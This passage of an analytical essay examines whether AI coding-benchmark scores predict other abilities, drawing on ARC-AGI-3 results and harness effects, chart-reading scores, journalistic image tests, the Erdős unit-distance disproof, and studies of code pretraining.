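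Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and those two models would rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI says current models do differ on time horizons and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, despite the high correlations. Comparing models released at about the same time is therefore a better test of whether coding scores predict anything else.

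### Two models with the same coding score

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, with 67 points each. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the keys do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but they assume basic knowledge of objects, physics and geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside.

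The score measures how quickly a player learns. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for models that need far fewer actions than people. A model that uses twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

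A model that finishes the first three of five levels in as many actions as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, although it has learned the whole game. A low score can therefore reflect either inefficient play or a failure to understand the game.

A score can also reflect the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, only about 42 grids would fit. The model had to work out the game again at each turn from an incomplete record.

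GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the 30.2% is from a harder, private set of games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's private score had risen in the same proportion as its public one, it would have been about 22%, and Claude Opus 5 would have led by 8 points instead of 22. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test the model at only one effort setting, which wasn't the highest.

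François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, while harnesses built for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and the "provider adapter" also preserves its private reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the same model at three levels of reasoning effort:

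| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, changing the harness shifted the score by 80 points, far more than the gap between the two models in July. The standard harness evidently measures, in large part, how well a model keeps track of a game through its own notes, which is closer to state tracking than to geometry.

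### Near-perfect scores, and what they carry over to

ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguishes between the best models. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. When the benchmark came out in March, the best score was 0.5%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used the provider adapter.

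A general ability to learn could explain such a rapid rise, but so could training on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on similar tasks raised scores on its first two benchmarks. Gemini 3 once used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colours. Specialised systems can also score well. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, whose winning entries all run offline, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

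*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. Its 70 games also hide the rules and the goal, but each position is a short line of text, with no grid to interpret. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games. Prime Agent is a harness that had reached 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. On the 20 hardest DiG-bench games, Claude Opus 5 did no better with Prime Agent than with a basic harness, so whatever Prime Agent added for ARC-AGI-3 apparently didn't help with these.

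To test how much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty is spatial, the same researchers rewrote five of its public games as short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, after scoring 0.4% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games in March. This suggests that the grids cause much of the difficulty, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The public games are easier, the basic DiG-bench harness keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and some of the original puzzles are so spatial that the text versions only approximate them.

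ARC Prize has evidence that poor perception does not explain low scores on its games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed for a few of the public games. The model received the grids in the same format both times, so it must have been able to read them. On another game, it scored 0% with and without that harness.

In its notes, GPT-6 Astra turned the ARC-AGI-3 games into a kind of algebra, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, load and direction. When it had access to a sandbox, it wrote a maze solver and a program that predicted the guards' movements. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 also translated games into algebraic notation. A model that is good at code may therefore do well on ARC-AGI-3 because it can turn a spatial problem into a programming problem. This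 works only when the model can get reliable coordinates.

### Reading charts

Surge AI's *Chartography* tests whether models can read specialised graphics from images, without being given coordinates. The graphics include contour maps, survival curves from medical trials and the candlestick charts that traders use. The questions require some professional knowledge as well as visual perception. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45% and Claude Opus 5 scored 27.3%. The two models had equal coding scores, but Claude Opus 5 scored higher on ARC-AGI-3.

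Over a wider range of models, coding predicts much better. All seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested on ExpertCrowd-SWE also have Chartography scores, and four have ARC-AGI-3 scores:

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE | Chartography | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 66.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 71.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 46.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 40.9% | 35.0% |
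| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 29.1% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 20.5% | 2.1% |

Across the seven models, the rank correlation between coding and chart reading is 0.93. Differences in age can't explain much of this correlation, because six of the models have dates between 11 August and 22 September 2026 on ARC Prize's list. The four models compared on ARC-AGI-3 rank in the same order as they do in coding, although their harnesses may have differed.

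Seven models are a small sample, and they differ in size and price as well as in skill. A company that spends more on a model will usually improve both its coding and its vision, so comparing cheap models with expensive ones can produce a misleading correlation, just as comparing old models with new ones can. The correlation is still useful for choosing a model, but less useful for working out whether coding and vision depend on the same underlying ability.

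The choice of coding benchmark also matters, because a benchmark that gives models similar scores can't predict how they will differ elsewhere. The four models that scored nearly the same on DeepSWE have chart-reading scores from 11.6% to 71%. SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation for models that score above 95%.

Surge AI's leaderboard doesn't show whether the models could use tools. They probably couldn't, because its 46.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 is close to the 44.8% that Anthropic reports for that model without tools. An agent that can crop and measure an image may do much better, as agents did on BenchCAD. The other models here have no comparable pair of scores, so the table can't show whether tools would narrow the gaps.

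### Geometric reasoning "on par with young children"

In June 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee tested whether AI models' image understanding had improved as much as their coding. His article for the newsletter Understanding AI, *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many picture problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier, while Google's Gemini models still could not. But he judged the geometric reasoning of both leading models to be on a par with young children's, and suggested that superhuman performance might require a new kind of architecture.

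He also concluded that if models get much better at maths and code but only slightly better at understanding images, more data and computing power may not be producing general intelligence.

The article's free introduction lists reading an analogue clock and counting objects as tasks that were difficult for earlier models, but only subscribers can see the 2026 problems, the number of attempts and the scores. The comparison with children is best read as a journalist's informed opinion about two models at one date, since it is not based on giving children the same test.

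The models ranked in the same order on Chartography as in his tests, with Claude Fable 5 at 34.8%, GPT-5.5 at 31% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 26.1%. Scores then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 71%, and Anthropic reports 73.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. These gains are evidence against the idea that progress in vision had stalled. They don't change the conclusion about geometry, because a model can learn to read values off a curve without being able to say how two shapes fit together. No one seems to have published a repeat of his tests on the later models.

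METR found a similar lag in 2025 when it applied its time-horizon method to benchmarks from several fields. Horizons for software, competition maths and science questions were mostly between one and a few hours. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. Coding scores would therefore have predicted the direction of progress in computer use but badly overestimated the level it had reached. METR's November 2026 update concentrated on AI research and doesn't show whether that gap has closed.

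### A theorem about points in the plane

In May 2026, a month before those image tests, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in plane geometry that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. This seems to contradict the conclusion that models have a childlike grasp of geometry.

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat sheet. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with unit sides, which gives three pairs. Four points can give five pairs if they form a rhombus made of two such triangles, compared with four pairs for a square. For large n, nobody can find the answer by trying arrangements.

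Erdős found a good arrangement with whole numbers. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about two pairs per point. But a grid also contains longer distances that occur more often. Two points are 5 apart if one is 5 steps along from the other, or 3 along and 4 up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, a point has 12 partners at distance 5:

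| Steps between the points | Number of partners |
|---|---|
| 5 along one axis, 0 along the other | 4 |
| 3 sideways and 4 up or down | 4 |
| 4 sideways and 3 up or down | 4 |

Shrinking the whole grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1, so there are about six pairs per point instead of two. At a distance of √65, each point has 16 partners, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². The best choice of grid therefore depends on how many ways a whole number can be written as the sum of two squares.

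With larger grids and better-chosen numbers, the count grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this means showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs.

A reader can check Erdős's argument line by line with arithmetic, and a drawing of a million points would not help. Such a proof is still geometry, but it is evidence of an ability to derive and perhaps construct shapes, not to perceive them.

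The French mathematician Bernard Morin, blind since childhood, became known for his work on turning a sphere inside out. He couldn't have read a chart, but that was no evidence that he was bad at geometry.

The unit distance result therefore refutes the claim that language models can't do serious geometry, but it is much weaker evidence about everyday spatial tasks. A model needs to find a proof only once, and a wrong attempt does little harm because others can check it, whereas someone who uses a model to place bolt holes needs it to be right nearly every time. The proof also came from a different model than the GPT-5.5 that Timothy B. Lee tested, so the two results may partly reflect a difference between models. Testing the same model on a set of theorems and a set of pictures about the same figures would show how much its performance differs between the two.

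### Does training on code help with anything else?

Even if coding and other abilities improve together, learning to code may not cause the other improvements. Testing this requires comparing two models that differ only in how much code they were trained on.

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that adding code to a model's training text improved its performance outside programming, but much less than it improved its programming. The models had 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to about 54%. Scores on factual knowledge rose by up to 4.2%, and performance on code rose about twelvefold.

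Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen found in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that a larger share of code in the pretraining data helped with maths and with tasks whose answers have a strict structure, but could hurt on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. This suggests that code teaches a model to handle formal structure, which would fit the gains Kim and colleagues found when models had to track the contents of boxes.

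None of these experiments was designed to measure spatial ability. The experiment with boxes comes closest, but a model can treat the boxes as lists of contents without considering where they are. In BenchCAD, a small model trained on the benchmark's CAD programs did far worse on families of parts left out of the training. This suggests that even practice at writing shapes in code carried over only partly to other shapes.

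To test directly whether training on code improves spatial reasoning, researchers could train three copies of the same model further. The first would get ordinary text, the second an equal amount of general code with drawing and geometry programs removed, and the third the same amount of code with more graphics and CAD programs. All three would then answer the same questions about shapes, once from pictures and once from written descriptions. If the second copy beat the first, programming in general would be improving spatial reasoning. If only the third did, the benefit would come from practice with geometry written as code. Small open models would be enough for a first attempt, though the answer might differ for a model the size of GPT-6.2 Astra.
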